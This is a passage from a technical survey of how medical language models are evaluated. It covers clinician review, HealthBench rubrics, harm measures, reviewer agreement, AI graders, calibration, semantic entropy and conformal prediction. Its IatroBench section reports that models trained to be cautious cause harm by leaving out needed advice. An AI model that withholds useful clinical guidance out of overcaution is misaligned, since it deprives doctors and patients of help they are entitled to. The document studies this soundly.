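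The largest comparison, *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), covered 56 models in 12 languages and found that nearly all of them performed markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Fine-tuning small models on translated medical questions raised their scores by almost 40% on average relative to their starting point, and more than tripled them in some cases. But the questions came from existing collections, mostly in English, so they test whether a model can answer familiar medical questions in another language, not whether its answers reflect which diseases are common in rural Senegal or which drugs a clinic there can obtain.

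A clinic with too little data to fine-tune a model can instead translate questions into English before giving them to the model. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, this raised smaller models' accuracy on African-language questions by nine points, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper used general questions, and mistranslating a symptom or dose could do more harm than mistranslating one of those.

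## Expert review against clinical standards

Most of the scores so far come from multiple-choice questions. A model that advises on treatment writes paragraphs, and it can recommend a sensible drug but leave out a scan the patient needs. It takes clinicians to find such faults, and their verdict depends on the clinical standard they use and on whether they know who wrote the answer.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

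A careful review has six steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims. "Start the drug at 80 mg and repeat the scan in three months" contains at least three: the drug, the dose and the date of the scan. A reviewer may accept two of them and reject the third.
2. Match each claim to a standard, such as a dated guideline passage or a biopsy result.
3. Mark the claim as agreeing with the standard, outdated (an earlier guideline gave this advice), contradicted, or unsupported (the reviewer finds no evidence either way).
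4. Record omissions, using a list of what a good answer should contain. Clinicians draw up the list before they read the answer, because a fluent text makes a missing item easy to overlook.
5. Have at least two clinicians mark the claims separately, without knowing which model or doctor wrote the answer or how the other reviewer marked it.
6. Let another clinician settle the disagreements, and report how many there were.

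Fourteen clinicians worked on the Chinese benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. Two set the scope, seven wrote the marking criteria, three checked the evidence behind them and two ruled on disputes. Every criterion that stated a medical claim needed at least one traceable source. The clinicians also matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" counted as different claims. A model that calls a shadow on a scan diagnostic of cancer when it is only suggestive has made an error, even if the patient turns out to have cancer.

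Reviewers need to be careful about marking claims "unsupported", because much accurate medical text has no citation. *MedProbeBench* (2026) split World Health Organization guidelines into single claims and found that only 42.92% had a citation, so a reviewer who failed every uncited claim would fail more than half of them. Definitions and descriptions usually had no citation, whereas claims about diagnosis or prognosis were expected to have one.

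### MedGemma's lung-cancer answer

The *MedGemma Technical Report* includes one long treatment answer in full, with an oncologist's comments, which is enough to try the procedure. The patient is a 62-year-old man whose lung cancer has spread to his liver, his bones and one small spot in his brain that causes no symptoms. His tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which certain drugs can target. It also has a high level of the protein PD-L1, which often makes immunotherapy a good choice.

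The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma recommended osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation, and regular brain MRI scans, with radiosurgery, a focused form of radiation, as an option if the brain lesion grew. The oncologist commented in ordinary prose, and the table sorts the main comments into the categories above.

| Claim or missing item | Oncologist's comment | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The EGFR mutation should decide the first drug, despite the high PD-L1 | Correct | Agrees |
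| Osimertinib works well in the brain | Correct, especially for a small lesion without symptoms | Agrees |
| Osimertinib alone is the preferred first treatment | A correct answer, but newer combinations have shown benefit over it | Outdated |
| Immunotherapy is an option after the targeted drug fails | Possible, but treatment has moved on | Outdated |
| Dose of osimertinib | Not mentioned | Omission |
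| Repeat scans of the rest of the body | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Drugs to strengthen the bones, or possible bone surgery | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Deciding together with the patient | Not mentioned | Omission |

The third row is debatable. The newer combinations are osimertinib with chemotherapy, and amivantamab with lazertinib, but the oncologist still called osimertinib a correct answer. Reviewers could mark the claim as agreeing or outdated depending on how strict they are, so they need a rule for such cases before they start. The date of the standard matters too, because a guideline written before the combinations had shown their benefit would have fully supported MedGemma's answer. The model cited FLAURA, the trial that established osimertinib over earlier drugs of its kind, to justify its choice, which fits the tendency of models to recall older evidence better than new.

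Google also asked for a succinct answer to the same question. MedGemma replied in one sentence, telling the doctor to start osimertinib and follow the brain lesion with MRI scans. The oncologist found this a little too brief and noted that it didn't mention radiosurgery. If reviewers checked only the accuracy of the claims, the short answer would do at least as well as the long one, because it makes fewer statements that could be wrong. They would see the difference only by also listing what each answer leaves out.

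One oncologist's comments on one case show that MedGemma can give outdated advice, but not how often it does. A licensing exam would probably miss this kind of error because exam takers choose the best of the listed options, which might not include the newer combinations.

### One radiologist and 306 chest X-rays

Google's larger review covered chest X-ray reports. A specialist in chest radiology looked at 306 X-rays and used a five-point scale to compare two reports on each, one by the original radiologist and one by an early version of the 4-billion-weight MedGemma. In 81% of cases, MedGemma's report would have led to the same clinical decision as the original or to a better one.

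That leaves about 58 X-rays for which the decision would have been worse. MedGemma's reports were also weaker on abnormal X-rays, where more was at stake. The specialist judged 49% of those reports equal or superior to the original, compared with 68% for normal X-rays. Both figures are lower than 81% because a report can be worse than the original without changing what the doctor does next.

The review has an advantage over automatic scores such as RadGraph F1, which treat the original report as correct. Radiologists make mistakes in routine work, and a reviewer who sees the image can give the model credit for avoiding those mistakes.

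The review's weakness is that it used only one radiologist, who knew which report came from the AI system. Google asked for neutrality, but a radiologist sceptical of AI might look harder for faults in its reports, and an enthusiast might excuse them. The 81% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 85%, which accounts for chance but not for either bias. A second radiologist would have shown how much the result depended on the first. Putting both reports in the same format and hiding their origin would also have helped, though a model's style can still reveal which report it wrote.

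In a similar review, 73% of reports from Med-Gemini, a larger Google model, led to the same or a better decision. The eight-point difference may be due as much to differences between the reviewers as to differences between the models.

### HealthBench and its successors

Expert review is slow, and a hospital that retrains a model every few months would have to repeat it each time. Clinicians can do much of the work up front by writing a rubric that lists what a good answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. A grader then checks each new model's answers against the rubric.

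OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the best-known example. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, and grouped the conversations into seven themes, among them emergencies and requests that lack necessary information. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. The score for one answer is

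$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of the criteria it meets}}{\text{total points of the positive criteria}}$$

Suppose a parent asks about a six-week-old baby with a fever. The grading criteria award 10 points for telling the parent to have the baby examined urgently and 5 for asking how high the temperature is, and deduct 8 for suggesting ibuprofen. An answer that sends the family to hospital but suggests ibuprofen and doesn't ask about the temperature earns 10 − 8 = 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%.

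An answer that included only the question about temperature would earn 5 of 15 points, or 33%, without advising that the baby see a doctor. A total can hide the most important failure, so a hospital should check the heavily weighted criteria individually. Averages over many conversations also hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average.

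HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, tests clinical work such as documentation, medical research and advice on patients. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians across 50 countries and 26 specialties. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the following scores, which the company corrected in late September.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
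|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria agreed by several physicians) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

All of these include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 fell by about 3.5 points. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 had a higher raw score than Astra (58.4 against 56.9) but ranked below it after the adjustment because its answers were longer. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on long answers, the model's raw score could rise without any improvement in the medical content.

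When OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, physicians' answers scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians had unlimited time and could search the web. These scores are weak evidence that the models would treat patients better than physicians would. Answers earn rubric points only for what they state, and a doctor writing to a colleague leaves a lot out. OpenAI also makes the test and some of the models that do best on it, a conflict of interest that *MDIA* warns about.

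A rubric is a set of medical claims that also need checking. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to medical evidence, so an answer graded as correct may reflect one physician's opinion. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI research neglects real treatment outcomes, tested this for HealthBench Professional by comparing its criteria with authoritative guidelines.

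| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline doesn't mention it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline says evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not a clinical matter, such as formatting | 150 |

Guidelines therefore support about 89% of the 985 clinical criteria, or at least 86% after allowing for errors by the language model that did most of the matching. This answers much of the objection in *GAPS*, at least for the newer test. But a model could lose points for following the guideline on the 28 criteria that guidelines contradict. Neither figure measures whether patients do better when their doctor gets a high-scoring answer.

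### Measuring potential harm

A rubric score adds up large and small faults, but a hospital also needs to know how often an answer could seriously hurt someone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this with 100 cases in which primary-care doctors at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. They changed details to hide the patients' identities. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug.

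Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 4 to 6 are for uncertain choices, which count as neither kind of harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise, it dropped one level.

Twenty language models and four clinical products that use retrieval made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical products had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

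The omission figure somewhat overstates the problem. The grading system often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The measure also assumes that a doctor treats the answer as a complete plan, but many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The general-purpose models improved when the prompt encouraged complete advice, so they already had some of the knowledge missing from their earlier answers. A hospital should try such a prompt before it fine-tunes a model to reduce omissions, but the prompt may not help, because the same instruction made the clinical products worse.

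Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small MedGemma model with LoRA on their public cases. It scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on their private ones. Expert-written criteria therefore don't stop a model from memorising a test, and a hospital that trains a model on its reviewed cases needs to test it on cases left out of training.

Doctors may not notice a model's omissions or use its correct advice. In a randomised part of the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with AI assistance than without it. Even with assistance, they left out many appropriate recommendations the model had made and scored below several of the AI systems working alone.

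*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from bad advice in the six models it tested. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 for Claude Opus to 2.28 for Llama 4 Maverick, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for harmful advice. A Claude Opus model assigned these scores, so Claude Opus's lead could partly reflect bias in its own favour. The pattern is a problem for developers who train models to be cautious. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission but only 0.09 for harmful advice, so a test of harmful advice alone would have rated it close to perfect.

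*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. These rates aren't comparable with those from *First, do NOHARM*, which cover specialist advice to doctors and count every case with at least one severe error.

### How far reviewers agree

All of these results rest on clinicians' judgement, and two clinicians often judge the same answer differently. Papers commonly report raw agreement, the share of answers on which both reviewers gave the same mark. It can look impressive when problems are rare, because two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

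$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each mark. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, and give the same mark to 90. If they flagged answers at random, both would flag a given answer with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

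$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Both reviewers flagged the same five answers as harmful, and each flagged another five that the other passed. When one reviewer flagged an answer, the other agreed only half the time, even though they agreed on 90% of answers overall.

Definitions of agreement also vary. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) counted a clinician and an AI grader as agreeing if their scores were within two points of each other, and had only 30 assessments. On a ten-point scale, two people who picked scores at random would meet that rule 44% of the time. *First, do NOHARM* similarly allows ratings up to two points apart, on a nine-point scale, in its figure of 95.5% reviewer agreement on appropriate and inappropriate actions. But in that study, 84% of the ratings were identical or had one reviewer a point away from the other two, so the looser rule doesn't overstate agreement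 by much.

HealthBench has the largest set of repeated judgements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa (agreement corrected for chance) is just under 0.4.

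Little of this disagreement comes from some reviewers being harsher than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while 81.8% depended on the particular case. Seven physicians were outliers, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. A hospital is therefore unlikely to get consistent marks just by choosing its reviewers more carefully.

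Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the patient's age, medications and test results to a review case should reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

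Some of the rest is probably inconsistency within each reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this because no physician marked the same case twice. But they cite a study of breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, in which pathologists who looked at the same sample again repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

This disagreement limits how much a benchmark can show. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for leading models, where differences in score reflect the marking more than the models. Similarly, if a hospital finds that a fine-tuned model and its base differ by only a point or two, it needs more cases, or more reviewers per case, before it can prefer one. Nearly all the HealthBench cases had exactly two reviewers, so when they disagreed there was no majority to settle it.

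### AI models as graders

Physicians can't grade every answer from every version of a model, so most large tests use an AI grader. Whether it can replace a clinician depends on the task, and finding a stated fact is an easy one. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to identify the diagnoses and next steps in a text and to judge whether a model had echoed a clinician. When an experienced clinician checked GPT-5.1's results, precision was at least 95% and recall at least 96%.

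Model graders also work well when they match an answer to a detailed rubric. The grader in *First, do NOHARM* identified each action in an answer, matched it to the list of options and passed the result to a second model for correction. On 1,410 labels, agreement measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.804 between the grader and physicians and 0.784 among the physicians. The physicians had made the hard decisions when they rated the options, so the grader only had to recognise which options the answer contained.

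HealthBench criteria leave more to the grader's judgment, such as whether an answer explains something clearly enough. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks, averaged over "met" and "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas give a range of 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians compared with each other, depending on the theme. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as a second physician would, which is a modest standard because physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases.

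A larger general-purpose model isn't necessarily a better grader. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared three graders with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. A grader made for the benchmark had an average macro F1 of 0.826. The small general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 0.777, and GPT-5.1, which marked more strictly, scored 0.759.

A model's performance on one clinical task is a poor guide to its performance on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested eight models as graders on five clinical tasks, and none matched the physicians' agreement with one another on all five. On emergency cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 88% of the time. But on a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude and GPT-5 each agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time,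 while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a panel of GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek that reached an agreement of 0.90 on rubric items about lung-cancer care. It also reports a kappa of only 0.67 for a model that sorted errors into four levels of clinical risk. Panels don't always improve grading. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI graders with clinicians in which the best grader reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining graders helped little.

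High raw agreement between an AI grader and human annotators can mislead, just as it can between two doctors. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini and trained annotators gave the same mark to 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5. If most of them met most of the criteria, chance agreement was also high, and GPT-5.4 mini could have missed a sizable share of the failures.

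An AI grader may also be biased toward answers that resemble its own, as GPT-5.5 was in the comparison with OpenEvidence. Wu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the grading with Claude and Gemini models, and OpenAI's models still ranked highest among the general-purpose ones. The risk of bias is greater for a fine-tuned model if the same AI system wrote its training answers and grades its results.

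*AI Consilium* recommends validating an AI grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since good agreement on factual completeness doesn't guarantee good agreement on safety. Two clinicians could mark a few hundred answers from the adapted model, and the hospital could then use the AI grader only for criteria on which it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Clinicians would still have to write the criteria and look for harms the criteria miss. Retraining can change the model's style or its typical errors, so clinicians should repeat a smaller check for each new version.

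### When guidelines conflict or don't exist yet

There are often several standards to compare an answer with, although the procedure assumes only one. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended breast screening every two years from the age of 40, while England's programme invited women every three years from 50. A model that tells a 42-year-old in Leeds to book her routine mammogram agrees with the US standard but contradicts the English one.

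The simplest solution is to state the country in the question and mark the answer against that country's guideline. If the question doesn't name the country, a fair rubric would accept either recommendation and might give extra credit to an answer that asks where the patient lives or mentions that advice differs by country. A model adapted for one country needs local criteria. The clinicians who worked with Zhao and colleagues all came from specialist referral hospitals in China, so their criteria may not suit a model meant for Kenya.

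Clinical practice also varies among doctors in the same country. For *First, do NOHARM*, specialists from different institutions reviewed each case so that one hospital's habits didn't become the standard. They added missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of cases. They could also link options as acceptable alternatives, such as two suitable antibiotics, so that a model wasn't penalised for choosing one over the other. However, most of the specialists worked in academic medical centres, and the tests they consider essential may not suit a rural clinic that can't perform them.

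Where a guideline is silent or says that the evidence is insufficient, reviewers can mark a claim as having no standard and judge whether the answer conveys the uncertainty. They shouldn't mark the claim wrong just because they would have chosen differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* attempts to judge whether answers convey uncertainty by using GRADE, a widely used system that rates the certainty of medical evidence from high to very low. The benchmark's scoring criteria take that certainty into account, and some deduct points. One author drafted the criteria, and physicians had not finished reviewing them at publication, so the scores are provisional.

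Reviewing a model's answers against clinical standards is harder for a new disease, because the first guidance may be wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against routine corticosteroids. In June 2020, a large British trial found that the corticosteroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. By September, the WHO recommended corticosteroids for severe cases. A model's suggestion to give dexamethasone to a ventilated patient would therefore have contradicted the guidance in April but matched it in October.

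During an outbreak, reviewers can compare an answer only with the guidance in force on a particular day, so they should record that date with every mark. For questions that the guidance doesn't cover, a panel of specialists can rate the options separately, as in *First, do NOHARM*, and leave the disputed ones unscored. Confirmed diagnoses and trial results will later provide a firmer standard. If the hospital has stored each answer as separate claims with their sources, its reviewers can re-mark only the claims that a new trial affects.

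## Tests of methods for finding a model's errors

A hospital that adapts a model in a few weeks may have only a few hundred expert-labeled cases. Automatic methods can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. Each method relies on a particular warning sign, such as low confidence or a change from the base model's answer, and misses errors without that sign.

### Answer probabilities

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the model's confidence. Software can estimate it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from how often repeated answers agree, or by asking the model for a numerical rating. The hospital then sends answers with confidence below a cut-off to a doctor.

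The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Software sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) measured this for eight general-purpose vision-language models on questions about radiology images and found all eight overconfident. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3-VL was 94.3% confident on average but right 60.5% of the time. Larger models were no better calibrated, and asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

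Recalibration worked much better. Platt scaling uses labelled answers to fit a simple curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic probability. On questions with fixed options, it cut the mid-sized models' average calibration error from 0.243 to 0.038. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports that this removed most of the calibration error in two language models. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%.

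Neither method adds information about which answers are wrong. Platt scaling preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so a model that was more confident in a missed fracture than in a correct pneumonia diagnosis remains so. Byun and colleagues improved the ranking by adding a measure of whether each answer depended on the image, which raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by 5.3 points on average.

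Fine-tuning can undo earlier calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score on translation, general questions and school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the score became worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 combinations and better in 104. The original model's results didn't predict which would happen. Scores based on token probabilities tended to be overconfident, while those based on agreement between repeated answers tended to be underconfident. A hospital therefore has to recalibrate after each round of training, and a cut-off chosen for the base model may be useless for the fine-tuned one.

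Evidence from medical models suggests overconfidence, though the comparisons are less controlled. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family, and found that UltraMedical was right less often when it was highly confident. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 44.28% for a version of LLaVA-Med and 27.68% for Molmo, a general-purpose model. Molmo isn't LLaVA-Med's base, so medical training may not explain the whole difference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that general instruction training also made calibration significantly worse, and that models were less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presented it as the user's.

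Training can also improve calibration. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes a LoRA method that trains MedGemma to state its confidence more realistically. The trained model's calibration error ranged from 0.097 to 0.184 across three sets of image questions of very different difficulty, a narrower range than any competing method achieved. *BaseCal* (2026) proposes recalibrating a model using signals from its base model. This requires no labels, so it would suit a hospital that has few.

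Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity can be overconfident too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives the example of a 62-year-old with hand pain from osteoarthritis. One wrong answer was that the immune system was attacking the cartilage, which would be plausible for rheumatoid arthritis. The classifier put the probability that this answer was correct at 1.000.

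### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Software samples the answers with some randomness and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If seven of ten answers diagnose a pulmonary embolism, two pneumonia and one heart failure, the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) found that semantic entropy predicted errors much better than an entropy based on the exact wording.

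*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3. They used base-10 logarithms, so this cut-off equals 0.69 nats and would reject the embolism example. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 499 questions remaining.

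The averages hide a serious weakness. The table covers the 500 questions that the researchers took from a public benchmark, 125 of each type.

| Question about | GPT-4o, all questions | GPT-4o, kept questions | GPT-4.1, all questions | GPT-4.1, kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 81.6% | 84.2% of 114 | 83.2% | 85.2% of 115 |
| Imaging plane | 71.2% | 79.0% of 105 | 76.0% | 77.8% of 117 |
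| Organ | 69.6% | 77.3% of 75 | 80.8% | 83.6% of 110 |
| Abnormality | 13.6% | 36.4% of 11 | 12.8% | 9.7% of 31 |

On these questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. About 14 of those 20 points came from the change in the mix of questions, because the filter removed nearly all the difficult ones about abnormalities. Removing them is still useful, since a doctor should answer those questions. But GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers to 31 questions about abnormalities and got only three right, so a radiologist who trusted the filter would have accepted 28 wrong findings.

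Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sampled answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common such errors are by sampling eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. The method is therefore least reliable on the questions that are hardest for the model, which may include much of a new clinical task.

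Methods that look for disagreement among a model's answers can miss errors that the model repeats consistently. On general questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 58% for semantic entropy. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's consistency on a medical concept didn't predict where it made mistakes, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent.

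Wang and colleagues tried to expose shared misconceptions by searching for documents that contradicted each unanimous answer and asking the model again. Across three exam collections, the majority answer changed more often when it was wrong (14.0% to 26.5% of cases) than when it was right (3.3% to 5.5%), but most wrong answers stayed the same. In a version of the MedQA test with neutral instructions, the model changed about 12 of the 100 wrong answers and 23 of the 646 right ones. If a changed answer is treated as a warning of error, about two thirds of the warnings were false and about 88 errors were missed.

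The method also takes a lot of computing, since fifteen answers make 105 pairs to compare for meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with 41% fewer samples.

### Conformal prediction and abstention

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible ones and controls how often the set contains the right one. It needs a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the developers didn't use for fine-tuning. For each case, software computes a score that is high when the model gave the correct diagnosis a low probability, such as one minus that probability. If the hospital will accept a miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off $q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where

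$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at most $q$. With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis that the model considers at least 15% likely.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds even for a bad model, though its sets of diagnoses will be large.

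The assumption behind the guarantee may not hold at a new hospital. If its scanner produces blurrier images, the model may give correct diagnoses lower probabilities, and more than 10% of their scores will exceed the cut-off. The same happens if difficult diseases are more common there. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, observed both failures with older image classifiers on tissue slides. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, fell below the target on slides from two new clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage, but few hospitals have that many labels for a new task.

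Akhtar and Tanveer found the same problem with vision-language models in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026). They calibrated four models on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, with a target coverage of 95%. On ordinary clinical photographs, the standard method's coverage fell to 81.0% with one model and 72.2% with another. The other two models stayed above 97%, but only because their sets contained an average of 4.9 of the five possible diagnoses.

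Good average coverage can also hide a disease that the sets often miss. In the other collection, one model had an average coverage of 91.2% but only 19.5% for the disease it covered least. MedSigLIP, the image-processing part of MedGemma, averaged 94.7%, with 47.3% for its least-covered disease. Akhtar and Tanveer's own method kept coverage of every disease above 95% in all eight tests, but only by returning sets too large to help a doctor choose a treatment. The sets contained an average of 6.7 of the seven possible diagnoses in one collection and 4.99 of the five in the other.

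*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that developers working with very small training sets usually assume an equal number of examples of each disease, although the mix among future patients is unknown. Its method uses the same few examples to adapt the model and build the prediction sets. These prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from the standard approach, and average coverage stayed close to the target.

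Many clinical tools must give one answer, so they can't return a set of possible answers. With abstention, such a tool answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refers the other cases to a doctor. Labelled calibration cases can show whether a threshold is strict enough. Suppose a hospital accepts errors in at most 5% of the tool's answers, and finds one error among 100 calibration cases above the threshold. If the true error rate were 5%, one error or none would occur only 3.7% of the time, so the threshold passes at the usual 5% significance level. Two errors or fewer would occur 11.8% of the time, so if the hospital had found two, it would need a stricter threshold or more cases. Testing several thresholds requires a stricter significance level for each test.

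Wang and colleagues applied this kind of test to the unanimous answers, scoring each one on the counter-evidence check and on whether the model's eight explanations agreed. With a maximum error rate of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, about a third of the whole exam, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Few doctors would accept that rate for treatment advice. The researchers needed 875 calibration questions to certify a maximum of 10%, and the system then answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. When they combined calibration questions from two exams, no threshold passed. A hospital would therefore need calibration cases from its own patients, and new ones when its patient population changes.

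### Checking answers with another model or a knowledge base

A second model can read every answer and pass only the suspicious ones to a clinician. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test on 1,664 answers about patient records. An automatic grader marked 78 as incorrect. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found clinically significant errors in 48, minor errors in 15 and no error in the other 15.

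The oncologist had to read less than 5% of the answers, but the 48 serious errors are a minimum because the review didn't include the 1,586 answers that the grader had passed. If 1% of those were seriously wrong, there would be about 16 more. A hospital can estimate how many errors its grader misses by having a clinician read a random sample of the answers it passes.

A checker may also share the first model's errors, especially if the two were trained on similar text. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) includes a test of facts that language models had extracted for a medical knowledge base. Of 1,888 labelled facts, 859 were wrong, and three models had all supported 82 of the wrong ones. A checker from a different model family will probably share fewer errors, but even agreement among three models doesn't prove a fact is right.

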